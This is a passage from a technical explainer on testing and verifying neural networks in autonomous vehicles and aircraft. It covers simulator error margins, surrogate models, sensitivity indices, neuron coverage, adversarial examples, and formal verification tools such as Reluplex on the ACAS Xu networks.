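Simulation reduces the number of real tests needed only if engineers can assume more about its errors. One approach is to require a safety margin that covers the likely error. Suppose that in 99 matched braking tests, the real car never stopped more than 0.8 metres beyond the simulated one. If the next test comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 99 percent chance that its error will be no larger. Engineers can then accept a simulated stop two metres short of a pedestrian and reject one that is half a metre short.

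This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest in their survey as one way to express the remaining gap. They warn that its guarantee holds on average over tests of the same kind, not for each scenario. The car might stay within 0.8 metres on 99 dry roads but slide much further on the one icy road. A 99 percent guarantee is also far weaker than safety-critical systems need.

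A different method combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to estimate an average. Suppose engineers want to know how much room a car leaves when it passes cyclists. In 100 matched tests, the average is 1.5 metres in reality and 1.7 metres in simulation. In 10,000 further simulated tests, the average is 1.6 metres. The 100 matched tests therefore seem to have been slightly easier than usual, by 0.1 metres, and the engineers correct the real average for this:

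estimate = real average + b × (average of all simulated tests − simulated average of the matched tests)

With b = 1, the estimate is 1.5 + (1.6 − 1.7) = 1.4 metres. The simulator puts the car 0.2 metres too far from the cyclist, but this error is in both simulated averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Statisticians call this method control variates. The survey cites Sim2Val, which applies it to paired real and simulated tests.

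The saving in real tests depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With many simulated runs and the best choice of b, the simulator multiplies the number of real tests needed for a given precision by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 reduces that number by 81 percent. The pass and fail totals from the corrupted laps in *Mind the Gap!* imply a correlation of about 0.63, which would reduce it by only 40 percent.

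The method helps little with very rare failures, because if no real failure occurs in the matched tests, engineers can't tell how well simulated failures predict real ones.

### Taking a guarantee into a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, approach the problem differently. They start from a safety guarantee that holds in one environment, then calculate how likely it is to apply in another. One of their examples is a simulated car that has to build up speed between two hills to reach the top. A neural network estimates its position from a noisy picture. The method has three steps:

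1. Divide the possible positions and speeds into small tiles, here 1,008 of them. Collect 100 pictures for each tile and count how often the network's estimate is wrong by each amount. Turn each count into an interval that should contain the true probability of that error.
2. Use a program called a model checker to find the combination of probabilities within those intervals that is worst for safety. This gives a minimum probability that the car reaches the top.
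3. Collect new estimates in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that its error rates also lie within the intervals.

The result is a minimum success rate that holds with a stated level of confidence. For example, engineers might be 90 percent confident that the system will succeed at least 95 percent of the time in the new environment. Wider intervals are more likely to cover the new environment, but they also include worse cases, which lowers the success rate that the model checker can guarantee.

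Peper and colleagues used a simpler task to test how well the method recognises a changed environment. In this task, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. Four unchanged environments scored between 65 and 78 percent. Ten environments with biased estimates all scored zero, and the agent's success rate in them had dropped from 100 percent to between 3 and 51 percent. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but the researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model. The guarantee was also cautious, with a lower bound of 58 percent on the success rate in an environment where the agent always succeeded.

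The scores are also weaker than they look, because the guarantee requires the error rates in every tile to lie within their intervals. The researchers report the median over all tiles, which doesn't show how well the worst half fit. If each of the simpler task's 576 tiles independently had a 99 percent chance of meeting the requirement, the chance that all of them met it would be only 0.3 percent.

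Each comparison was between two simulated environments. The method could in principle transfer a guarantee from a simulator to the real world, and the researchers plan to apply it to drones, but they did not test that transfer in this study.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

One response to unrealistic graphics is to learn the simulator from recordings of real driving. In neural reconstruction, a program builds a three-dimensional model of a street from a recorded drive. A popular method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones. Engineers can then render the street from viewpoints the camera never recorded.

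A generative world model learns from many recordings to predict what a car's sensors will detect next, given what they have just detected and what the car does. It can therefore produce scenes that nobody has recorded. According to the survey, the robotaxi company Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several kinds of sensor and lets its users control the scene. The announcement describes what the model can produce, but checking whether a car would behave the same way in the real scene requires matched runs.

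*In the Driver's Seat* reports that practitioners still saw problems with how Gaussian splatting handles materials, reflections and objects that change shape. Generated images can also contain objects that should not be there. More realistic images do not correct errors in the simulated car's physics.

A reconstruction is most accurate near the original camera's path, because it was fitted to images taken there. If the car under test swerves, the program has to generate views the camera never recorded and simulate how other road users would react to a manoeuvre that never happened. Safety tests often involve such manoeuvres, so a good match with the recording is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in those tests.

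Testing one learned model with another can also be circular. Suppose neither the driving network nor the world model was trained on images of a mobility scooter lying on its side. When engineers request one, the world model may generate something closer to an ordinary bicycle, which the driving network recognises easily. The car passes the test because both models have the same gap in their training data. Adding a second simulator trained on similar recordings would not help, since it would probably have the same gap.

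Engineers can test a learned simulator against real recordings that were not used to train either the simulator or the driving network. Stocco and colleagues did a similar check on a network that estimated their model car's position on the track from camera images, because the car could not measure its position itself. They had trained the network on simulated images that another network had altered to look real. To test it, they placed the real car at known positions and took 6,638 photographs. The average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. Recordings used to test a learned simulator have to include the rare situations that the safety claim is about, which are also the hardest to collect.

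### What regulators require of a test environment

In June 2026, the vehicle regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 does not have legal force yet. The countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

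According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), Global Technical Regulation No. 26 requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone is not enough. UN News (2026) reports that their test environments, including virtual tools, must also meet strict credibility criteria.

A co-chair of the drafting group explained in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the regulations rely less on prescribed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after the vehicle is on the road. This suggests that manufacturers will have to argue that each simulator is good enough for its purpose. Earlier UNECE guidelines, which the survey describes, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. More detailed guidance on the new rules,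 including how to assess simulators, is still in draft and could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that manufacturers can use it to support their evidence under Regulation No. 185, but that it does not replace the regulation's own requirements. It qualifies an environment at three levels:

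- **Performance** concerns the simulation environment itself. Matched runs on a test track are one kind of evidence for it.
- **Development process** concerns how its makers built it. A simulator that passed its checks last year may no longer be accurate after an uncontrolled change to its tyre model.
- **Usage** concerns what engineers do with it. The simulator in the 2025 experiment was adequate for a planner that received true obstacle positions, but using it to approve the camera network would have been a mistake.

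Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, welcomed it but wants it extended to the latest simulation methods. Developing a learned simulator includes choosing its training data, so an assessor would also need to know whether the driving network had learned from the same recordings.

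## What does mapping inputs to outputs show about a network?

Even a credible simulator only shows what happens under the conditions engineers run in it. In input-output mapping, engineers record a system's outputs over the range of its inputs, without looking inside it, and use the record to predict what it will do at points they didn't test. Most people would make the same kind of inference about an emergency brake. If it stops a car in time at 50 and at 60 kilometres per hour, they would expect it to work at 55 too, even though nobody has tested that speed.

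### Choosing the test points

The simplest plan is a grid, which tests every combination of chosen input values. Suppose the result of a braking test depends on five inputs: the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's speed, the grip of the road and the sensor delay. Ten values of each require 100,000 runs. If the delay turns out to have no effect, nine out of every ten runs are redundant, because they repeat the same combinations of the other four inputs.

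A Latin hypercube sample wastes fewer runs than a grid. To plan 1,000 runs, engineers divide the range of each input into 1,000 equal slices and shuffle each input's slices separately. The first run uses a value from the first slice in each shuffled list, the second run uses a value from the second, and so on. If speed is one of five inputs, the sample covers 1,000 different speeds, while a grid with four values per input covers only four speeds in 1,024 runs.

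The sample covers each input evenly but may not cover their combinations. An unlucky shuffle could pair high speeds with large gaps nearly every time, so engineers often generate many samples and keep the one whose points are most spread out.

### Filling in the rest with a surrogate

Engineers can then fit a surrogate model to the results, such as a polynomial or the Gaussian process that Moss and colleagues used for their runway detector. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that a surrogate takes so little computation that engineers can evaluate it under far more conditions than the simulator could run, but that it adds further assumptions and uncertainty.

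Engineers usually check a surrogate against runs they did not use to fit it. This measures its typical error but can easily miss a small region where the system behaves differently. Suppose the brake fails only when the speed is within a certain 2 percent of its range and the gap is within a certain 5 percent of its range, which together make up 0.1 percent of all combinations. If engineers fit the surrogate to 200 random runs and check it on another 200, there is a two in three chance that all 400 miss this region. If they do, the surrogate passes the check and predicts that the brake always works.

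### Which inputs matter

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in an output comes from each input. The first-order Sobol index of input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. To compute it, hold Xᵢ at one value and average Y over all the other inputs. Repeat this for other values of Xᵢ, see how much the average varies, and divide that variance by the total variance of Y.

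Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second. The sensor delay varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, which adds between 2 and 10 metres to the stopping distance. Road grip makes the rest of the distance vary evenly between 25 and 40 metres. The variances are 5.3 and 18.8 square metres, so the index is 22 percent for the delay and 78 percent for the grip. An engineer who wants more predictable stopping distances should work on the tyres first.

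An input can matter a lot and still have a first-order index of zero. Suppose a network misses 20 percent of pedestrians whose clothes match the background, dark on dark or light on light, and none of the others. If all four combinations are equally common, the average miss rate is 10 percent for both dark and light clothes, so the index for clothing is zero. The index for the background is also zero, although the two inputs together explain all the variation in the miss rate. Engineers can detect this with the total Sobol index, which measures how much Y still varies when every input except Xᵢ is fixed. In this example, it is 100 percent for both inputs.

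Neither index is designed to find rare dangers. If a brake fault adds 30 metres to the stopping distance in one run out of 10,000, it accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. An engineer who uses the indices to decide which inputs to leave out of later tests would drop the brake fault.

The indices also depend on how often each input value occurs, so they need a realistic operational profile. The standard interpretation assumes that the inputs are independent. A common method of estimating the indices for five inputs takes seven batches of perhaps 1,000 runs each. Engineers often save time by running the batches on a surrogate, but the indices then describe the surrogate.

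### What justifies a claim about untested points

No number of tests says anything certain about the points in between unless engineers also know how fast the output can change. Suppose they know that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If each of d inputs runs from 0 to 1 and the tests form a grid with spacing h, every possible input lies within h√d/2 of a test. The output there can differ from the nearest test result by at most Lh√d/2. To keep that difference below e, engineers need about

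(L√d / 2e)ᵈ

tests. The table shows this number for L = 10 and e = 0.1.

| Inputs | Tests needed | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 5 milliseconds |
| 5 | 17 billion | 5 hours |
| 10 | 10²² | 310 million years |
| 20 | 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³³ years |

Even the best arrangement of test points would need at least 4 × 10⁴¹ tests. Each test covers the inputs within a distance of 0.01, and in 20 dimensions a ball of that radius fills only 2.6 × 10⁻⁴² of the space.

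Every pixel in a camera image is an input. The taxiing network that Julian and colleagues tested had only 128 inputs, and the formula gives about 10³⁵² tests for it. For a greyscale photograph with a million pixels, the number of tests has 4.7 million digits.

Engineers also have to find L. For a mechanical part, it may follow from physics. Testing can't supply it, because the steepest change between any two tests only shows that L is at least that large. For a network, engineers can multiply together the largest factors by which each layer could stretch the distance between two inputs. The result is a valid L but usually far too high, since it assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as much as possible. If ten layers can each stretch a distance threefold, L is 59,049, and even a network with five inputs would need about 10²⁹ tests.

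### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets it wrong. Attackers usually make one by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the image's pixels to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, calculates whether each pixel should be slightly brighter or darker to increase the loss, changes all the pixels accordingly, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats.

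The node from the previous section shows why this works. An attacker who changes each of its 10,000 pixels by an invisible 0.01 can shift its sum by 10, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.1. An engineer who tested only random changes would therefore conclude that the node is about a hundred times steadier than it is. Similarly, in Julian and colleagues' simulation, calculated pixel changes steered the aircraft off the taxiway and random ones did not.

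This node has an L of 10, the value in the table. The invisible change moves the photograph by a distance of 1, which is 100 times the distance that a single test can cover. Two photographs that look identical to a person can therefore be far apart as inputs to a network. Engineers who test a network on a clear photograph and a hazy one have no basis for assuming that it handles all the photographs between them.

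An attacker's exact pattern of pixels is unlikely to occur naturally, but networks can also be unstable under ordinary changes to their inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a driving network that correctly chose to turn left when given a road photograph, but chose to turn right, towards the guardrail, when given a slightly darker copy. ISO/IEC's draft specification *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) lists instability under small input changes among the reasons to test AI systems continuously.

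### Covering the operational design domain

Engineers can't test every input, so they look for another way to judge whether their tests are thorough. One option is to measure how much of the operational design domain the tests cover. The *Concept Paper*, preliminary guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), suggests dividing the domain into boxes by its operating parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and counting the examples in each box to find conditions the data set doesn't cover.

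Dividing each of ten parameters, such as altitude and hour, into four bands gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and 100,000 photographs can cover at most a tenth of them. Covering a combination is also weak evidence, because photographs taken at the same altitude and hour can differ in many other ways. EASA warns that such parameters may not describe images in enough depth, since nobody can list every possible background. It expects engineers to combine several methods and rely heavily on expert judgement.

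Combinatorial testing makes the number of boxes manageable by covering only small combinations of factors, such as pairs. Suppose the ten factors have four levels each, and include weather (clear, rain, fog or snow) and light (dawn, day, dusk or night). They form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of levels each, or 720 combinations in total, such as "fog at dusk". Every test covers 45 of these, one from each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

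If a fault appears whenever two particular levels occur together, these tests will trigger it. They may miss a fault that needs three, such as fog at dusk on a wet road, because 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 combinations of three levels.

Generalising from one tested input to similar inputs is riskier for neural networks than for conventional software. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, point out that software testers assume that inputs which exercise the same part of a program either all fail or all pass. Adversarial examples violate this assumption. For example, a network may recognise a cyclist in the only foggy dusk scene in the test set but miss her in another scene with the same labels.

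### Neuron coverage

Running a network on a single photograph executes nearly all of its code, so Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of the share of lines executed. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In most of the networks they tested, one random input strongly activated less than 10 percent of the neurons.

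The testing tool DeepXplore starts with an ordinary image and several networks trained for the same task. It adjusts the image both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tool doesn't need a test oracle to supply the correct answer. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its tests reached 34 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But it can't detect an error that all the networks share, and shared errors are likely if the networks learned from similar data.

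These results do not show that coverage helped, since DeepXplore was also searching directly for disagreements. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined this by generating 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They used two standard adversarial attacks, with an added term that favoured activating more neurons. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a good test set.

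| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes many errors | 2 | 33 |
| Contains realistic images | 1 | 44 |
| Leads to a balanced mix of predictions | 3 | 21 |

The method may exaggerate the harm, because an attack that also has to activate neurons is optimized less for causing errors. The attack's average success rate fell from 65 percent without the neuron-activation term to 35 percent with the strongest version of it. Still, only 2 of the 64 correlations between neuron coverage and errors were strong and positive, and there should have been more if coverage were a good guide to test quality.

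A coverage figure is also hard to interpret because it depends on the chosen threshold. On unaltered images, the eight networks averaged 86 percent coverage at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent at a threshold of 0.75.

Most other studies agree that neuron coverage is a poor guide. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies of coverage for neural networks. One of the earliest, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. It suggested that tests with high coverage had found faults because they came from a search for adversarial examples. According to the 2025 review, neuron coverage rises when a test set contains more kinds of object, at least while the number of kinds is small. Surprise coverage, which measures how much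 a network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data, was better at detecting errors but less sensitive to variety.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success when they ignored the network under test and measured the variety of the images. A separate, ready-made network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. They treated each list as an arrow in space and measured a test set's diversity as the volume its arrows span, so a near copy of an image adds almost nothing. Across four data sets and five networks, more diverse test sets revealed more faults, while coverage had no correlation with faults. Some of the link between diversity and faults may come from how the researchers counted faults. They grouped errors on images with similar features, and a test set with more varied features will tend to reach more of those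 groups.

Newer versions of neuron coverage also have problems. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, replaces the threshold with a measure of how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the coverage score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

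The inventors of Neural Coverage ignored any test that lowered the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same set of images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10 percent below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues don't think coverage should be judged only by how well it predicts errors, because a test set of only difficult cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary conditions untested. They recommend comparing coverage measures on networks with known faults, including deliberately planted ones. They also describe Input Domain Coverage, which again uses combinatorial testing. A second network compresses each image into a few learned features, and engineers count how many combinations of those features their tests include. This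 measure correlates strongly with fault detection, but someone still has to check that the learned features include the ones that matter for safety.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Coverage measures help engineers choose inputs, but someone still has to decide whether each output is right. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking how two outputs relate. Engineers may not know the ideal steering angle for a photograph of a bend, but slightly darkening the photograph should hardly change it. If the network's angles for the two versions differ by 20 degrees, at least one is wrong.

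Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that test driving networks this way. DeepTest applies simple transformations to road images, while DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. With either tool, engineers can turn one unlabelled photograph into many tests, although 20 versions of one street are far from equivalent to 20 independent scenes.

The assumed relation between the change in input and the change in output has to be true. Mirroring a photograph should reverse the steering angle in an empty car park, but on a public road it also puts the car on the wrong side, so the relation may not hold. If heavy snow is added to an image, a different output may be correct because a car should drive differently in snow. The transformed image must also still show the same thing as the original. One study in the 2025 review found that test generators often produced plausible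 images whose original labels no longer applied.

Passing these tests shows that a network is consistent, but not that its steering is correct. A network that always steers straight ahead would drive off the road at the first bend, yet it passes both tests because it gives the same angle for dark and light photographs, and mirroring an angle of zero leaves it at zero.

### Where mapping works

Mapping suits systems with few inputs whose outputs change smoothly. A small network that takes five numbers about the traffic ahead and returns a braking force may be suitable. Its engineers could run 17 billion inputs in a few hours. If they can also show that L is no more than 10, they can bound the output over the whole range. A yes-or-no output jumps from one value to the other, so engineers can map the score behind the decision instead.

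For a camera network, engineers can reduce the number of inputs by describing scenes instead of pixels. Moss and colleagues, for example, mapped their runway detector over only two inputs, the approach angle and the distance. Such a map describes the detector and the image generator together, and holds only for the scenery and other conditions that the generator kept fixed. It may also change sharply between nearby inputs. The taxiing network was easiest to fool in the gaps between painted dashes, and a grid with points further apart than the dashes could miss those gaps.

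For small networks, a program can sometimes prove a claim about a whole range of inputs directly from the weights, so engineers may not need to test a grid of inputs.

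## Can a network's behaviour be proved for every input?

Formal verification tries to prove a claim about a network for every input in a region, including untested ones. Engineers define the region and a set of forbidden outputs, and a program works out from the network's weights whether any input in the region can produce a forbidden output. For a braking network, they might check whether the braking force can ever be less than half its maximum when the closing speed is above 10 metres per second and the gap is under 15 metres.

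If the program finds an input that violates the property, called a counterexample, engineers can run the network on it to confirm the violation. If the program shows that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole region. Often the program runs out of time, and engineers don't learn whether the property holds.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, a scaled closing speed between 0 and 2. It has two rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which return their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

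h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), braking force y = h₁ − h₂

The force rises with x until it reaches 1, then stays there. Engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. As x runs from 0 to 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. The force therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because they combine values that can't occur together. For example, the upper bound combines h₁ = 2, which requires x to be 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

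Splitting the input range tightens the bounds:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Three pieces are enough to prove the limit of 1.5, but a limit of 1.01 would take 100 pieces between 1 and 2 alone. The number of pieces multiplies with each added input, as the number of points in a test grid does.

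A program can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU unit is on, passing its sum through, or off, returning zero. If both units are on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. If h₂ is off, y equals x, which is then at most 1. These two cases are enough here, but a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The best current tools reduce the need for splitting by bounding each unit's output with straight lines. In the example, h₂ is never less than x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. h₂ is also never more than x/2 on this range, so y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This gives the true range, 0 to 1, without any splits. In deeper networks the lines fit less well and the gaps add up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split.

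### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. That network has five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, from "strong left" to "strong right", with "clear of conflict" meaning that no turn is necessary. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

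*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten requirements on these networks. The program treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violated constraints one at a time with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. After it had split on about a tenth of the 300 units, tighter bounds on the variables often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

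| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
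| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

Reluplex also proved the other three requirements, each on one network.

The 35 refutations were caused by an error in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even if the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The refutation in the last row did reveal a fault, because the network's output did not match the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain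 the network.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of these proofs covers a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collides depends on a series of advisories and on how it moves between them. An advisory to turn right and another to turn left a few seconds later might each satisfy every requirement, yet together leave the aircraft on a collision course.

Closed-loop reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible flights at once:

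1. Start with every position the aircraft might be in.
2. Compute which advisories the network could issue from anywhere in that set. If there are several, pair the set with each of them.
3. Use the equations of flight to compute everywhere the aircraft could be when the next advisory is due.
4. Check whether any of the resulting sets includes a collision, then repeat from step 2.

Programs make the sets slightly too large so that they include every possible flight. If no set includes a collision, no flight in the model does. If a set does include a collision, that collision may be a false alarm caused by the extra space.

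In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used this method on ten encounters, including a head-on approach. The aircraft's starting position could vary by up to 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. With each of two tools, NNV and nnenum, they found that the aircraft always stayed more than 500 feet from the intruder. On average, an encounter took 172 seconds with nnenum and about 39 hours with NNV.

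The result assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speeds, that the intruder never turns, and that the networks receive exact positions. It involves only five of the 45 networks. In one encounter, the two tools' simulations of the same flights differed by an average of 243 feet in one coordinate, although both tools found the encounter safe.

Encounters outside these ten can end in a collision. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million random encounters at equal altitude, varying the positions, headings and speeds. Eight ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with about 600 when it kept turning gently to the right, so the results depend heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight.

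Sheikhi and Bak thought the tools of the time probably could not verify the full range of encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) had simplified the problem by rounding the positions and other values that the networks receive, and then worked backwards from collisions. They concluded that the prototype was unsafe.

### What the tools can handle now

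Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, answered 94 percent of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Nearly a third of those questions concerned tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), so the overall result overstates how well the tools perform on large networks.

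| Task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, the ten requirements | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Photograph classifier, with one or more pixel values changed | 138 million | About 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers, with every pixel value changed by up to 0.4 percent of its range | Up to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
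| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of +1 or −1 | Up to 1.8 million | Up to 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all refuted |

Three tools answered all the ACAS Xu questions, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A huge network can be easy if few of its units switch on or off within the input region. Even a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can be hard, because it contains operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

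In most image tasks, the requirement is that a network keeps its answer when a given picture changes slightly. Tasks with fewer inputs can cover more general requirements, such as a larger input always leading to a larger output, or a controller's safety certificate holding in every possible state.

### Errors in the tools

Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, made 955 such errors. NeuralSAT made 94, nnenum (a later version of the tool from the closed-loop study) made 58, and the winner made 1.

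Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool's false claim that a property holds goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some questions with known answers, such as networks that encode logic puzzles, and others with counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Errors on the remaining questions can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be better at this task, but it gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. The transformer questions can't show whether its claims are true, because their creators had removed nearly all the cases in which an attack succeeds.

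A tool could instead write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Such checks would also help with tools whose code few people have studied, such as Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second with no incorrect results.

### What a proof leaves out

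Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. If the true maximum braking force is 1, a processor may compute 1.0000001, and another processor adding the same numbers in a different order may get a different last digit. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct result. Engineers can partly allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

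For images, the proofs cover small regions around pictures that engineers already have, so they do not cover the next picture the camera takes. One competition task covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even networks trained to resist small changes often fail larger tests. One classifier in the competition labelled 57 percent of its test pictures correctly. When every pixel value could change by up to 3 percent of its range, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stayed correct for 35 percent of the pictures. It timed out on about 1 percent, so for roughly 20 percent, a change within that limit turns a correct label into a wrong one.

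Engineers also have to write the requirement as mathematics, and nobody has a formula for what counts as a pedestrian in a picture. They can get around this by attaching a second network that generates the camera picture. A competition task does this for an aircraft taxiing controller, which leaves only four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 problems in the task. Their proofs cover every picture the generator can produce, but a real taxiway may look different from all of them.

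### A proof beside a sampled estimate

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the running times of nnenum and random simulation. By their figures, verifying an average encounter took as long as simulating about 520,000 flights. If none of those flights had ended in a collision, the zero-failure bound would put the collision rate below about 6 in a million, with 95 percent confidence, for starting positions drawn at random from the same area. The proof covers every starting position in the area and does not depend on how likely each one is.

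Random testing is easier to extend than proof. Engineers can add sensor noise, delays and a turning intruder to a simulator and run it again. A proof requires them to describe each addition mathematically, which may make the problem too hard for the tools.

Engineers can combine proof with random testing when a proof covers only part of a region. In seven of the ten encounters, an earlier method had proved safety for only 75 percent of the starting area. If all starting positions are equally likely, the collision probability is at most 25 percent. About 3,000 random flights from the unproved quarter, all without a collision, would lower that limit to 1 in 4,000, at 95 percent confidence. Without the proof, engineers would need about 12,000 flights to reach the same limit.

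## What do explanation methods compute, and what faults have they found?

Engineers can't prove that a neural network recognises pedestrians in camera images, but they can try to find out which parts of an image led to its answer. If the network answered "pedestrian" because of the painted crossing under someone's feet, it may fail on a street without one.

Engineers use explanations to support the claim that a network is right for reasons that will still hold outside the test set. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanations could become a way to certify systems, by showing whether they rely on physically meaningful features.

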